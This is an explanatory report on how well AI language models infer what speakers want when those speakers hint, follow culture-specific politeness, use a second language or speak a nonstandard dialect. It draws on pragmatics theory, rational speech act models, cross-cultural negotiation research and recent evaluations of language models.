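# How accurately AI infers what speakers want across communication styles, dialects and languages

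## The task of working out what each speaker has at stake

Stake inference means estimating, from what people say in a conversation, what each of them stands to gain or lose from the group's decision and how much it matters to them. Anyone who chairs a meeting does this, and software increasingly does too. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write up meetings, summarise public debates and help to settle disputes, all of which require some estimate of who wants what. *Togedule* (2025), for instance, presents a scheduling tool in which a language model recommends a meeting time to the organiser, taking into account each attendee's priority and preference.

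People express what they want in different ways. Some hint, some follow rules of politeness that outsiders don't know, some are speaking a language they learned at school, and some speak a dialect that differs from the language of most published text. If a model understands plain speakers of the standard language more accurately than it understands these people, the group's decisions will suit them less well, quite possibly without anyone noticing. Few researchers have measured this directly. Most studies test a skill that stake inference depends on, such as understanding a hint, but a model can have that skill and still misjudge what a speaker has at stake.

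### Input, output and confidence

The input is a conversation in which every turn is labeled with its speaker's name. For each person, the output gives either a priority order, which ranks the issues from most to least important to them, or a set of weights, which also show how much more one issue matters than another. Both should include a confidence level, because a vague remark justifies only a vague estimate, and low confidence gives an assistant a reason to ask for clarification. Scoring the output requires ground truth, which is a record of what each participant really wants, ideally one that does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the conversation.

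Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, give a formal version. Several parties negotiate over several issues, and each party has private scores for the options on each issue. An observer keeps a list of hypotheses about a party. Each hypothesis $h$ contains a weight $w_m$ for every issue $m$ and a function that rates the options on that issue. When the party makes an offer $d$ and says something, a language model turns the words into a signal $z$, which consists of a target ("the budget") and a stance ("prefers", "opposes"). The observer then updates the probability of each hypothesis:

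$$P(h \mid d, z) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(z \mid h)\,P(h)$$

For a signal that issue $x$ is important to the party, $P(z \mid h)$ is that issue's share of the total weight, $w_x / \sum_m w_m$. The probabilities over the hypotheses serve as the confidence.

Stake inference covers only estimating what each speaker has at stake. Acting on that estimate is a separate ability. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models that could infer a counterpart's preferences did not reliably use them when bargaining.

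### Four colleagues choose a day

Four invented colleagues have to choose a Friday, a Saturday or a Sunday next month for a training course. All four say plainly that they could do the Friday if they moved some work. Then they discuss the weekend.

Ruth says Sunday is impossible. Kenji, who is Japanese, says Sunday "may be a little difficult". Élise, whose first language is French, says about Saturday, "Eventually I can come." Marcus, a speaker of African American English, says, "I be working Saturdays."

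Ruth means what she says, but Kenji means no. According to Japan Intercultural Consulting's *Expecting a direct answer from the Japanese may be “difficult”*, Japanese people in business know that calling an idea "difficult" means it will not work. JETRO, Japan's trade agency, says Japanese people prefer to settle differences indirectly and in private, without confrontation or loss of face (the public self-image that polite speech protects). Both pages are decent evidence that "difficult" can be a refusal, but poor evidence that it always is, because they generalise about a whole country for foreign businesspeople.

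Élise, who speaks French, uses "eventually" to mean "possibly". *Claire's Clear Writing Tips* (European Commission, 2016) warns Commission staff that French *éventuellement* and German *eventuell* mean "possibly", whereas English "eventually" means "certainly" or "later on".

Marcus means that he usually works on Saturdays. In African American English, the uninflected "be" marks something that recurs. The *Survey chapter* on the variety in APiCS Online, an atlas of language structures, translates "Sue be singing" as "Sue usually sings". A reader who thinks "be" is a mistake for "am" will think Marcus has a shift this coming Saturday and is free on Saturdays next month.

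A literal reading mistakenly takes such utterances at face value. The table shows how this affects the decision. Each number rates how much trouble holding the course on that day would cause that person, from 0 (no trouble) to 10 (cannot come).

| Speaker | True cost: Fri | Sat | Sun | Literal record: Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Kenji | 3 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
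| Élise | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Marcus | 3 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **15** | **20** | **12** | **0** | **11** |

The literal reader picks Saturday, which seems to inconvenience nobody. But Marcus is at work that day, and Élise may not turn up. Friday was the right choice. A group that gave every member a veto, instead of adding up the inconvenience to each, would go wrong in the same way, because the only veto in the literal record is Ruth's, against Sunday.

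Correcting only some of the misreadings does not help much. If Marcus sees the plan and objects, Saturday's recorded cost rises to 10, which is still the lowest of the three. If Élise then explains herself as well, Saturday's recorded cost rises to 15 and the group moves to Sunday. Sunday is the worst day of all, but its recorded cost is only 11 because the record still lists Kenji as mildly inconvenienced. The group chooses Friday only once somebody has corrected all three misreadings.

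These mistakes are avoidable. The plural in "Saturdays" should make a reader hesitate, and current models can recognize the grammar. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, gave excerpts from recorded interviews to two small models from April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Both found every excerpt that contained habitual "be". But the prompt included a definition of the feature and an instruction to look for it, so the result doesn't show whether the same models would apply the grammar unprompted while working out who is free on which day.

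### The kinds of error

Marcus's stake is *missed* because the record contains nothing about him and next month's Saturday. Models often leave things out when they summarize conversations. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had annotators check 192 summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B. About 30% left out at least one whole turn, most often from the middle of the conversation. These were chats between one person and an AI assistant, so the rate may well differ for meetings.

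Élise's stake is *reversed*. She expressed a doubt about Saturday, but the record lists a promise to come. Her entry and Marcus's are both 0 in the table, but her error is harder to catch because anyone who checks the record against the transcript will find a sentence that appears to support it. Ramnath and colleagues have a category for this, "changed meaning", which includes misreadings of ambiguous or idiomatic phrases.

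The reader has noticed that Kenji would rather avoid Sunday but has underestimated how strongly, scoring the importance of keeping it free at 1 instead of 10. This also moves Sunday from first to second place in his priority order. The update rule of Konishi and colleagues helps locate the error. An observer might start out thinking Kenji's true row and his literal row equally likely. A signal that keeping Sunday free is important to Kenji has probability 10/13 under the true row and 1/4 under the literal one, so it raises the observer's belief in the true row from 50% to about 75%. A second such signal would raise it to about 90%. But the language model has to extract the signal first. If it treats "a little difficult" as a passing remark, the belief stays at 50%. The method also assumes that signals are broadly truthful. Kenji isn't lying, but a parser that expects people to say how strongly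 they object will still underrate his objection.

There is evidence of this error in real group decisions. Lim, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making*, studied 47 chats in which three to five friends in Japan chose a restaurant that they then had to visit. OpenAI's GPT-5 read each chat and filled in a table of how every person felt about every restaurant, a task very close to stake inference. It scored 0.82 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both wrong and missing entries. It scored only 0.38 on the reasons behind the preferences.

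GPT-5 tended to err by reading people as too positive, which Lim and colleagues call an optimism bias. This bias would hurt Kenji. In the five groups where GPT-5 did worst at judging how people responded to each other's suggestions, it labelled as "agreeable" 96% of the responses that human annotators had called "moderate". In the five groups with the lowest scores for preferences, it took 8.3% of negative views for neutral ones and 13.5% of neutral views for positive ones. The ground truth came from researchers who labelled the chats, so the scores measure agreement with expert readers, who may themselves have misjudged what the friends wanted.

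The remaining kind of error is a stake *credited to the wrong speaker*. Suppose the record says that Élise works every Saturday and that Marcus might be busy. The total for Saturday is still 15 and the group still picks Friday, so the outcome doesn't reveal the mistake, but later somebody asks Élise to swap a shift she doesn't have. Speaker labels in a transcript should make this error rare, but software often assigns those labels from a recording and can get them wrong. *MSU-Bench* (2026) tested models on questions about audio with several speakers. When weaker models made errors, they tended to answer that they could not tell, while stronger models tended to pick the wrong person. Wrong-speaker choices made up about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Flash's errors in the second tier of questions.

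### How a good average hides them

Suppose a model infers what is at stake for 100 people, 80 of them direct speakers and 20 indirect. It is right about 90% of the direct speakers and 65% of the indirect ones, so its average accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 65% = 85%. Of the 15 people it misreads, 7 are indirect speakers, though they make up only a fifth of the group. The difference in accuracy between the two groups, called the accuracy gap, is 25 points. The average doesn't show this gap, because a model that was right about 85% of each group would have the same average.

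The smaller a group is, the less its low accuracy reduces the average. If only 5 of the hundred speakers were indirect, the same model would average almost 89%. A developer could also raise the original average from 85% to 89% by improving accuracy for direct speakers from 90% to 95%, without helping anyone else.

Errors also add up within a conversation. If misreadings are independent, the model reads all four members of a group correctly 66% of the time when all are direct, but only 47% of the time when one is indirect. The direct speakers in the mixed group therefore get worse decisions too.

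Real results also show that an average can hide whose stakes a method infers poorly. In a simulated negotiation over a sports facility, Konishi and colleagues compared their method with simply asking the language model to guess everyone's scores. The average errors were nearly equal, at 159 for their method and 163 for direct guessing (lower is better). But their method did worse for the environmental party (201 versus 129) and better for the union (120 versus 185). GPT-4.1 played every party, so dialect and culture cannot explain these differences. Some stakes are just harder to infer with a given method.

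*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) examines online consultations, where software predicts how participants would have voted on proposals they never saw. This is related to inferring what speakers want, but it starts from votes rather than talk. In the paper's illustration, the software gets 75% of the votes right, yet a proposal's approval drops from 80% to 40%. Across the prediction methods tested, average accuracy had little relation to how far a method distorted the overall pattern of support. It was quite closely related to accuracy for the worst-served group, so improving the average usually helps everyone somewhat. But the average doesn't show how large the gap between groups is. Measuring that requires a stratified evaluation, which reports accuracy separately for each kind of speaker.

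### Four traits, often in the same person

Four traits might produce such a gap. *Indirect speech* has an intended meaning that differs from or goes beyond its literal meaning. *Culture-specific politeness* is the set of conventions a community uses to soften requests and refusals, such as saying "difficult" to mean "no". A *second-language speaker* is using a language they learned after their first. A *nonstandard dialect* is a rule-governed variety of a language that differs from the one taught in schools and used in most published text.

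For clarity, each colleague has roughly one trait, but real people combine several. Kenji is indirect, follows a Japanese convention, and is probably using his second language if the meeting is in English. When a model misreads him, we can't tell from his case alone which of these caused the error. An English manager who says that Sunday "might be a bit tricky" can also mean no, even when speaking their first language. Marcus can hint, and Élise may be the bluntest person in the office.

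Membership of a group also doesn't determine how a person talks. According to APiCS Online, some people grow up speaking African American English, while others learn it as a second variety or use it only with close friends. It varies by region, and most, but not all, of its speakers are African American. De Timmerman and colleagues looked for five of its best-known grammatical features in 100 excerpts from interviews with its speakers, and 37 of the excerpts contained none of them.

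French speakers vary too. *Emploi déconseillé de l'emprunt éventuellement*, from Quebec's language office (OQLF), advises against using *éventuellement* for something that is sure to happen, a sense it attributes to English influence. Some people in Quebec presumably use the word this way, so a colleague from Montreal who says "eventually" may mean what an English speaker would. Similarly, another Japanese speaker in Kenji's position may find Sunday a little difficult but be willing to come. A model that treated every Japanese "difficult" as a refusal would make the opposite mistake and record an objection he never had.

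## Why the same need can be said in ways a listener misreads

To understand a remark, a listener needs to know what its words mean and have some idea of how the speaker chooses words. Two listeners with different ideas of how the speaker chooses words can interpret the same sentence differently. Most work on the subject goes back to the philosopher H. P. Grice, who lectured on it at Harvard in 1967.

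### What speakers say and what they imply

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, separated what a speaker says from what the speaker implies, which he called an *implicature*. In one example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy, and praises only the student's English and attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. The teacher must know more about the student, and must know that the reader wants to hear it, so the likeliest explanation is that the rest was too unflattering to write down.

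This reasoning rests on what Grice called the *cooperative principle*, that people normally contribute what the conversation needs at that point. Under his more specific maxims, speakers should give as much information as the others need and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a belief the speaker might hold that would make the remark cooperative. That belief is the implicature if the speaker can expect the listener to work it out.

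The maxims support two opposite conclusions about what Kenji meant in the scheduling example by "Sunday may be a little difficult". One is that Sunday is possible, because a cooperative speaker who couldn't do Sunday would say so, knowing the group needs to know. The other is that he can't do Sunday and is understating on purpose. Grice's example of this is "He was a little intoxicated", said of a man known to have broken up all the furniture. Listeners who know about the furniture recognize the understatement, but a newcomer would think the man was only slightly drunk.

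In Grice's theory, working out an implicature depends on shared knowledge. The listener needs the ordinary meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and some background knowledge, and both people must have all of this and assume that the other does too. People from different communities often assume this wrongly. Grice also described how much a listener can learn from a sentence alone, assuming that the speaker is "speaking standard English, and speaking literally". A speaker who hints is not speaking literally. A French speaker's "eventually" or the habitual "be" of African American English departs from standard English, so the listener misunderstands the words themselves before working out any implicature.

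Sometimes even a well-informed listener can't settle on one reading. Grice accepted that when several explanations could each make a remark cooperative, its implicature is indeterminate between them. A speaker who says Sunday is "a little difficult" could mean that it is impossible, that it is possible but inconvenient, or that they would like somebody to ask about it.

### Face, and the objections to it

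Grice mentioned "Be polite" as a further maxim but did not develop it. *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) did, drawing mainly on English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. It explains polite wording as a way for speakers to protect face, their own and their listeners'. *Positive face* is the wish for other people's approval, and *negative face* is the wish to act without interference. Turning down a colleague's proposed meeting date threatens both kinds of the colleague's face, since it finds fault with the proposal and obliges the colleague to look for another date.

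A speaker with something threatening to say can say it baldly, soften it with friendliness or deference, hint at it, or keep quiet. Brown and Levinson call hinting going *off record*, which means choosing words that leave no single clear intention for anyone to pin on the speaker. The choice depends on how weighty the act $x$ is:

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

Here $D$ is the social distance between speaker $S$ and hearer $H$, $P$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R$ is how serious an imposition the act is in that culture. Speakers use more indirect wording as the total increases.

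The formula implies that the same person with the same need will speak plainly to a friend and hint to a department head, so directness is not a fixed trait of the speaker. It also implies that wording can get softer as the matter gets more serious. If Kenji's Sunday would force everyone else to change their plans, asking for it imposes more and calls for more tact. A listener who takes soft wording as a sign of a weak preference will therefore make the worst mistakes about the needs that burden the group most.

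Critics particularly attacked Brown and Levinson's claim that this model applies in any society. Matsumoto's *Reexamination of the universality of face* (1988) argued that Japanese people care most about their position in the group and its acceptance of them, rather than their own territory. Japanese grammar lends this some support, because even "today is Saturday" takes a different verb form depending on who is listening. Speakers therefore have to mark the relationship even when nothing they say threatens anyone. According to Pizziconi's *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, Matsumoto and the linguist Sachiko Ide objected to the central role that Brown and Levinson gave to strategy, because the situation itself triggers much polite marking. A listener who took such forms as signs of reluctance would be misreading a grammatical requirement.

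Scholars of Chinese raised related objections. In a 1990 paper, Yueguo Gu discussed a host who presses a dinner invitation on a guest who has already declined. On Brown and Levinson's account, the host is imposing. By Chinese convention, the host is being warm, and the guest may have declined only out of courtesy, so a listener who takes the refusal literally could misunderstand a guest who intends to come. Chinese also has two concepts for what English calls "face". EBSCO's *Face-negotiation theory* describes *mien-tzu* as external and concerned with influence and authority, and *lien* as internal and concerned with honor and integrity. Haugh (2005) reports that the great majority of these critics, who mostly study languages other than English, object that the wish for autonomy central to negative face is an Anglo-American preoccupation.

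The universal model has defenders. *About face* (O'Driscoll, 1996) revises the basis of positive and negative face to uphold both as universal. Pizziconi thinks the Japanese critics helped create too stark a contrast between languages in which speakers choose to be polite and languages in which social rules decide for them. The dispute affects how much a listener has to learn. If Brown and Levinson are right, a listener can use one theory of speakers everywhere and adjust the values of $D$, $P$ and $R$, but if the critics are right, the listener has to learn some communities' conventions from scratch.

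### Hints as deniability

Grice treated conversation as a joint effort, as did Brown and Levinson. Pinker, Nowak and Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech*, pointed out that people's interests also conflict, and that speakers often don't know whether a listener is friendly. Their main example is a driver who considers bribing a police officer to avoid a ticket.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver can offer a \$50 bribe to avoid a \$200 ticket, that an arrest for bribery would cost \$5,000, and that half of all officers are honest. Saying nothing costs \$200. An open offer costs 0.5 × \$50 + 0.5 × \$5,000 = \$2,525 on average. A hint about settling the matter on the spot costs an average of 0.5 × \$50 + 0.5 × \$200 = \$125, because a corrupt officer accepts and an honest one, unable to prove anything in court, writes the ticket. The hint is cheapest only because the corrupt officer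 will act on vaguer words than the honest one will. In the simplest version of the model, where both kinds of officer respond to directness in the same way and in proportion to it, the driver does best by either saying nothing or making an open offer.

Pinker and colleagues extend this to situations where the only penalty is awkwardness. An employee who can't work Sundays and is unsure how the manager will react is in a similar position. If the employee only hints at the problem, a sympathetic manager will pick up the hint, and an unsympathetic one will have nothing to resent because the employee hasn't openly refused.

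People also hint when everybody understands the hint. Pinker and colleagues explain this by *common knowledge*, which exists when each person knows something, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that, and so on. If Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines, both know that he proposed sex and she refused. But neither can be certain that the other knows they know, so they can carry on as friends as if he had never asked. If Harry had asked for sex outright, they could not have kept up that pretence.

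This creates two difficulties for software that assists a group. First, Pinker and colleagues note that an eavesdropper can follow a plain statement but needs the lead-up, the tone of voice and the speaker's body language to interpret a hint. Software that reads a transcript is in the same position. Second, if the software interprets the hint correctly and writes "Kenji refuses Sunday" in the shared minutes, it creates the common knowledge that the speaker may have been trying to avoid.

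The 2008 paper is mostly theory, but Pinker (2011), in *Indirect Speech, Politeness, Deniability, and Relationship Negotiation*, describes later experiments that separated indirectness from politeness. People who needed to impose on somebody's time favored polite wording but did not hint. They hinted when the message was a bribe, a threat or a sexual overture. Blum-Kulka, in *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests*, similarly found that Israeli informants rated hints as not very polite. A test of stake inference should therefore vary indirectness and politeness separately. If everyone in Kenji's line of business takes "difficult" as a no, the phrase gives him little deniability, so courtesy is a better explanation for it.

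### Why nationality is a poor guide

In *Beyond Culture* (1976), the anthropologist Edward T. Hall distinguished *high-context* cultures such as Japan's, where much of a message lies in the situation and in what people already know about each other, from *low-context* cultures such as Germany's, where most of it is in the words. The distinction offers a shortcut for guessing who will hint, and textbooks on intercultural business communication rely heavily on it, but the evidence for it is thin. In a 2008 review of 224 articles from business and technical communication journals, Peter Cardon found that researchers had tested few of the claims built on Hall's model and that the results often contradicted it, especially on directness.

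The theories above give further reasons to doubt Hall's labels. Hall counted the United States as low-context, but the etchings, the veiled threats and the hint to the traffic officer are all familiar from American life. In Brown and Levinson's formula, directness depends on the listener as well as the culture. Hall's label might serve as a first guess about a stranger, but a few turns of that person's speech are better evidence.

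### A listener who reasons about the speaker

The *rational speech act* model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns Grice's reasoning into arithmetic. It starts with an imaginary literal listener $L_0$, who hears an utterance $u$ and rules out every meaning $m$ of which it is false:

$$L_0(m \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](m)\,P(m)$$

The term $[\![u]\!](m)$ is 1 if the utterance is true of that meaning and 0 if it is false, and $P(m)$ is the prior, the probability of the meaning before anyone speaks. A speaker $S_1$ then favors utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right meaning:

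$$S_1(u \mid m) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\ln L_0(m \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

$C(u)$ is the effort of saying $u$, and $\alpha$ is how consistently the speaker picks the best option. The real listener $L_1$ applies Bayes' rule to this model of the speaker:

$$L_1(m \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Suppose Sunday is equally likely to be a deal-breaker or a minor nuisance, and "a little difficult" is literally true of both. Suppose also that $\alpha$ is 1 and talking takes no effort. One speaker chooses between "a little difficult" and "impossible", which is true only of a deal-breaker. This speaker always calls a nuisance "a little difficult", but calls a deal-breaker that only one time in three. Hearing the phrase therefore lowers the probability of a deal-breaker from 50% to 25%.

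Another speaker never says "impossible" to colleagues and chooses between "a little difficult" and "fine". Because "fine" is true only of a nuisance, this speaker always calls a deal-breaker "a little difficult", but describes a nuisance that way only one time in three. Hearing the phrase now raises the probability of a deal-breaker from 50% to 75%, although its literal meaning has not changed. The two speakers differ only in what else they might have said, which a listener in a meeting has to guess. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) note that researchers commonly write these lists of alternatives by hand.

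Yoon and colleagues (2020) extended the model to explain why a speaker might avoid the blunt alternative. In their version the speaker weighs several goals:

$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pres}}\,U_{\text{pres}} - C(u)$$

$U_{\text{inf}}$ rewards accuracy, $U_{\text{soc}}$ rewards making the listener feel good, and $U_{\text{pres}}$ rewards coming across as both kind and honest. The weights $\omega$ depend on the speaker's aims. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) describes the experiment behind this model. Participants read about somebody giving feedback on a performance rated from zero to three hearts, then chose the reply from eight options that combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". For the worst performances, speakers who wanted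 to be both informative and kind tended to say "wasn't terrible" rather than "was bad". Someone who hears "wasn't terrible" has to infer the speaker's aims as well as the verdict. The experiment concerned feedback in English, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't test inferences about priorities.

### One phrase, three conclusions

Real speakers can choose from more than two sentences, so it is simpler to work with how often they use a phrase. The figures below are invented, and the prior probability that Sunday is a deal-breaker is again 0.5.

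| Listener's assumption about the speaker | Says "a little difficult" if a deal-breaker | Says it if a minor nuisance | Probability of a deal-breaker after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.05 | 0.30 | 14% |
| Indirect | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% |
| Equal odds of either | 0.325 | 0.25 | 57% |

The top row comes from 0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.14, and the other rows use the same formula. The listener who is unsure about the speaker reaches 57%, above the 45% midpoint between the other two, because the phrase is also evidence about the speaker. Indirect speakers use it 40% of the time overall and direct speakers 17.5%, so hearing it raises the probability that the speaker is indirect from 50% to 70%.

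All three listeners reasoned correctly from their assumptions. The listener at 14% will probably schedule the course for Sunday, and the listener at 57% has good reason to ask.

### Misreading and missing information

An accuracy gap between direct and indirect speakers can arise because the listener has the wrong model of the speaker, or because the words carry too little information for anyone to interpret them reliably. If a speaker said "a little difficult" equally often about deal-breakers and nuisances, the phrase would leave the probability of a deal-breaker at 50%, and no listener could improve on the prior.

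Both causes can operate at once. Suppose a listener assumes that everyone is direct and must interpret the phrase as either "deal-breaker" or "nuisance". The listener will always choose "nuisance", which is right for 86% of the direct speakers who use the phrase and 25% of the indirect ones, a gap of 61 points. A listener with the right model of indirect speakers would choose "deal-breaker" for them and be right 75% of the time, so the wrong model accounts for 50 of the 61 points. The other 11 would remain however good the listener was, because the phrase is less informative when indirect speakers use it.

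With real speakers nobody knows these frequencies, and a low score doesn't show whether the software had the wrong model of how the speaker talks or the words held too little information. In practice, the only way to tell is to give the same transcript to in-group listeners, people from the speaker's own language community. If they infer the speaker's stakes much better than the software does, the information was there and the software had the wrong model. If they do no better, the words probably held too little information, though software might in principle pick up cues that people miss. Better training, or a note about how the speaker talks, can correct a wrong model, but only a further question can supply missing information.

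People often interpret the same indirect remark differently. For *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) had three trained annotators read 300 short scenarios, each ending in a remark such as "That's certainly one approach", and choose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 depending on the type of remark. All three chose the same emotion in only 14% of scenarios. In one scenario, someone whose sibling keeps skipping a turn to cook says it's fine and offers to make dinner again. One annotator chose sadness, another surprise and the third joy.

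Those annotators were naming emotions, which is harder to do consistently than saying whether somebody can come on Sunday. The speakers were also fictional, so there was no ground truth. The annotators may have disagreed because the remarks lacked information or because they imagined different speakers. Either way, their disagreement shows that a few human readers can be an unreliable standard, even when they share a language.

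### Where a wrong model could come from

Training text may give a language model the wrong expectations about a speaker. The model learns which wordings go with which meanings from that text, much of which is in standard English. If direct speakers wrote most of it, the model's default expectations will resemble theirs. With the frequencies in the table, a listener who learned from text that was 95% direct and 5% indirect would put the probability of a deal-breaker at 21%. The phrase would count as evidence of a deal-breaker only if indirect speakers supplied more than about 38% of the text. The same reasoning applies to habitual "be" or a French speaker's "eventually" if most writers in the training text use those words differently.

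This is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. A name, an earlier turn or the language of the meeting can indicate what kind of speaker to expect, so a model doesn't have to fall back on its default. Its training text also includes business guides that explain what "difficult" means in Japan. Zhao and Hawkins found that in their own writing, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, relied on hedging and similar distancing more than people did, even where people preferred warmth. A model that hedges often could still take other people's hedges literally, but the finding makes it harder to argue that models haven't seen enough indirect English.

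An experimenter could test part of the hypothesis by keeping the transcript fixed and adding a sentence about how the speaker usually talks. If accuracy for indirect speakers rises, the model could already interpret them but was assuming the wrong style by default. If it doesn't, either the model never learned the convention or the words don't convey what the speaker wants. The experimenter would need to test in-group listeners on the same transcript to find out which.

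## How well people read each other's priorities across cultures

People also misread each other, so a low score for AI means little without a human score for comparison. Simulated negotiations can provide that human score. In many of them, researchers give each participant a private table of how much each outcome is worth, then use it to check how accurately others infer that participant's priorities.

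Brett and Okumura (1998), in *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation*, compared 30 simulated negotiations between an American and a Japanese participant with 47 between two Americans and 18 between two Japanese. The mixed pairs achieved lower joint gains than either kind of same-culture pair. Negotiators in mixed pairs also understood less about each other's priorities and about an issue on which their interests were compatible.

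### Joint gains

Joint gains are the extra value two sides create when each gives way on what matters less to them. In *Negotiating Globally*, Brett describes trying to buy thirty pumpkins in a French village for a school Halloween party. The grower was unwilling to sell all of them. When Brett asked why, the grower said she needed the seeds for next year's planting. Brett promised to bring the seeds back after the party, and the grower sold her all the pumpkins.

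In an invented example, a supplier and a buyer are negotiating over a delivery date and a warranty. The supplier would get 80 points from a late delivery date and 20 from a short warranty, while the buyer would get 30 from an early date and 70 from a long warranty. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50 points, for a total of 100. If the supplier chooses the date and the buyer chooses the warranty, they get 80 and 70, for a total of 150.

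The buyer and supplier can find that trade only if at least one of them realises that their priorities differ. A buyer who assumes that the supplier also cares most about the warranty will expect a dispute over it and settle for halfway. The opposite trade, worth only 50 points in total, is unlikely between people, because each side knows its own priorities and would refuse. Software that drafts a compromise for both sides lacks this direct knowledge, so it could misread their priorities and propose the opposite trade.

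Joint gains are still a rough measure of understanding. Brett and Okumura found that even when information about priorities was available, mixed pairs were less able to use it to create joint gains. *Culture and Negotiation* (Brett and Crotty, 2007), a review of this research, also lists possible causes that have little to do with listening. For example, the American participants in the 1998 study were more self-interested, and the mismatch in goals may have led mixed pairs to stop too early. The lower understanding of priorities is therefore the more relevant result for stake inference.

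### Priorities that nobody states

Adair, Okumura and Brett (2001), in *Negotiation behavior when cultures collide*, coded transcripts of American and Japanese managers to see how they exchanged information. The Americans shared information directly, whoever they were facing. The Japanese managers shared it indirectly with each other but changed their behaviour with Americans.

"Indirectly" has a narrower meaning here than in theories of hinting and politeness. According to Brett and Crotty, the Japanese negotiators inferred each other's priorities from the pattern of proposals and counterproposals. Suppose a supplier offers delivery in eight weeks with a one-year warranty, then responds to the buyer's objection by offering eight weeks with a two-year warranty. The supplier has moved on the warranty but not the date, so the date probably matters more to the supplier. A listener waiting to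 hear "our main concern is the date" will miss this, as will software that only extracts stated preferences. The update rule of Konishi and colleagues has a separate term for offers, so it could in principle detect the pattern.

In the mixed pairs, the Japanese managers did most of the adapting, but Brett and Crotty report that the Americans still did not understand their Japanese counterparts' priorities. Adair, Okumura and Brett conclude that the two styles account for only part of the shortfall in joint gains. Language may account for some of the rest, since at least one person in a mixed pair is normally working in a second language.

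Indirect exchange can work well between people who share the habit. In *Culture and negotiation strategy*, Adair, Brett and colleagues (2004) studied same-culture negotiations in France, Russia, Japan, Hong Kong, Brazil and the United States. The cultures with the highest joint gains shared information either directly or by a mixture of direct and indirect means, and none relied on indirect means alone. A meta-analysis by Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) found that frequent offers covering several issues at once predict joint gains, after controlling for how much information negotiators share in other ways. Such offers evidently carry information about priorities, so an outsider who fails to infer a priority from them probably has a wrong model of the speaker rather than too little evidence.

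### Has the result held up?

Imai and Gelfand (2010) write in *The culturally intelligent negotiator* that studies have consistently found lower joint profit in negotiations across cultures than within them, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. One study they cite, by Natlandsmyr and Rognes (1995), had 12 Norwegian pairs, 12 Mexican pairs and only 6 mixed pairs. The mixed pairs did worse than the Norwegian pairs but about as well as the Mexican pairs, whereas Brett and Okumura's mixed pairs did worse than both comparison groups.

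Adair and Brett ran a larger study in 2005, with 45 mixed pairs (Americans with negotiators from Hong Kong or Japan) and 191 pairs in which both people came from cultures of the same type, direct or indirect. According to Brett and Crotty, the mixed pairs asked and answered questions much as direct negotiators do, but did not seem able to turn the answers into offers, and their joint gains were lower. This supports the 1998 finding about using information, but is weaker evidence of whether the negotiators had understood each other's priorities.

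Much of this work also comes from one circle of researchers, and sometimes from the same recordings. A 2007 follow-up found that early offers were associated with higher joint gains in Japanese pairs and lower ones in American pairs. *Looking inside Japanese-Japanese Intracultural Business Negotiation*, an article in *Kyoto Economic Review*, points out that the follow-up used data gathered in the late 1990s for the 2001 study. The follow-up is therefore not an independent replication, and business habits may have changed since then.

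Individuals also differ in how well they negotiate across cultures. Imai and Gelfand used a questionnaire to measure cultural intelligence, the ability to adapt to people from other cultures, in 124 American and East Asian negotiators, then analysed transcripts of their negotiations a week later. Pairs with higher scores exchanged information more productively, which predicted joint profit. Cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and international experience did not predict better exchanges. The lower score in each pair mattered more than the higher one, which fits the earlier finding that the gap remained when only the Japanese side adapted.

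Based on these studies, people probably infer priorities less accurately across cultures than within them, at least between Americans and Japanese. A fair test of software should therefore compare it with listeners from the speaker's own culture and from another, because it could match the outsiders and still miss much of what can be inferred from the words.

### The KODIS corpus

*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a newer collection of disputes, contains most of what such a test needs. Its 4,061 participants, recruited from over 75 countries between November 2023 and June 2024, each played the buyer or the seller in a quarrel about an online purchase. The buyer ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived, and wants a refund. The seller insists that the listing named no player and that all sales were final. Each has posted a damaging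 review of the other.

Before they talk, both participants divide 100 points among four issues according to how much each matters to them:

- whether the buyer gets a refund
- whether the other side withdraws its review
- whether they can keep their own review up
- whether they receive an apology

They also write a sentence explaining the importance they gave each issue. The points determine a bonus of up to \$3, on top of \$3.50 for taking part, so participants have a reason to take the points seriously. They then take turns sending text messages in English. After eight messages, they can propose a settlement or walk away. About 18% of the disputes ended without agreement.

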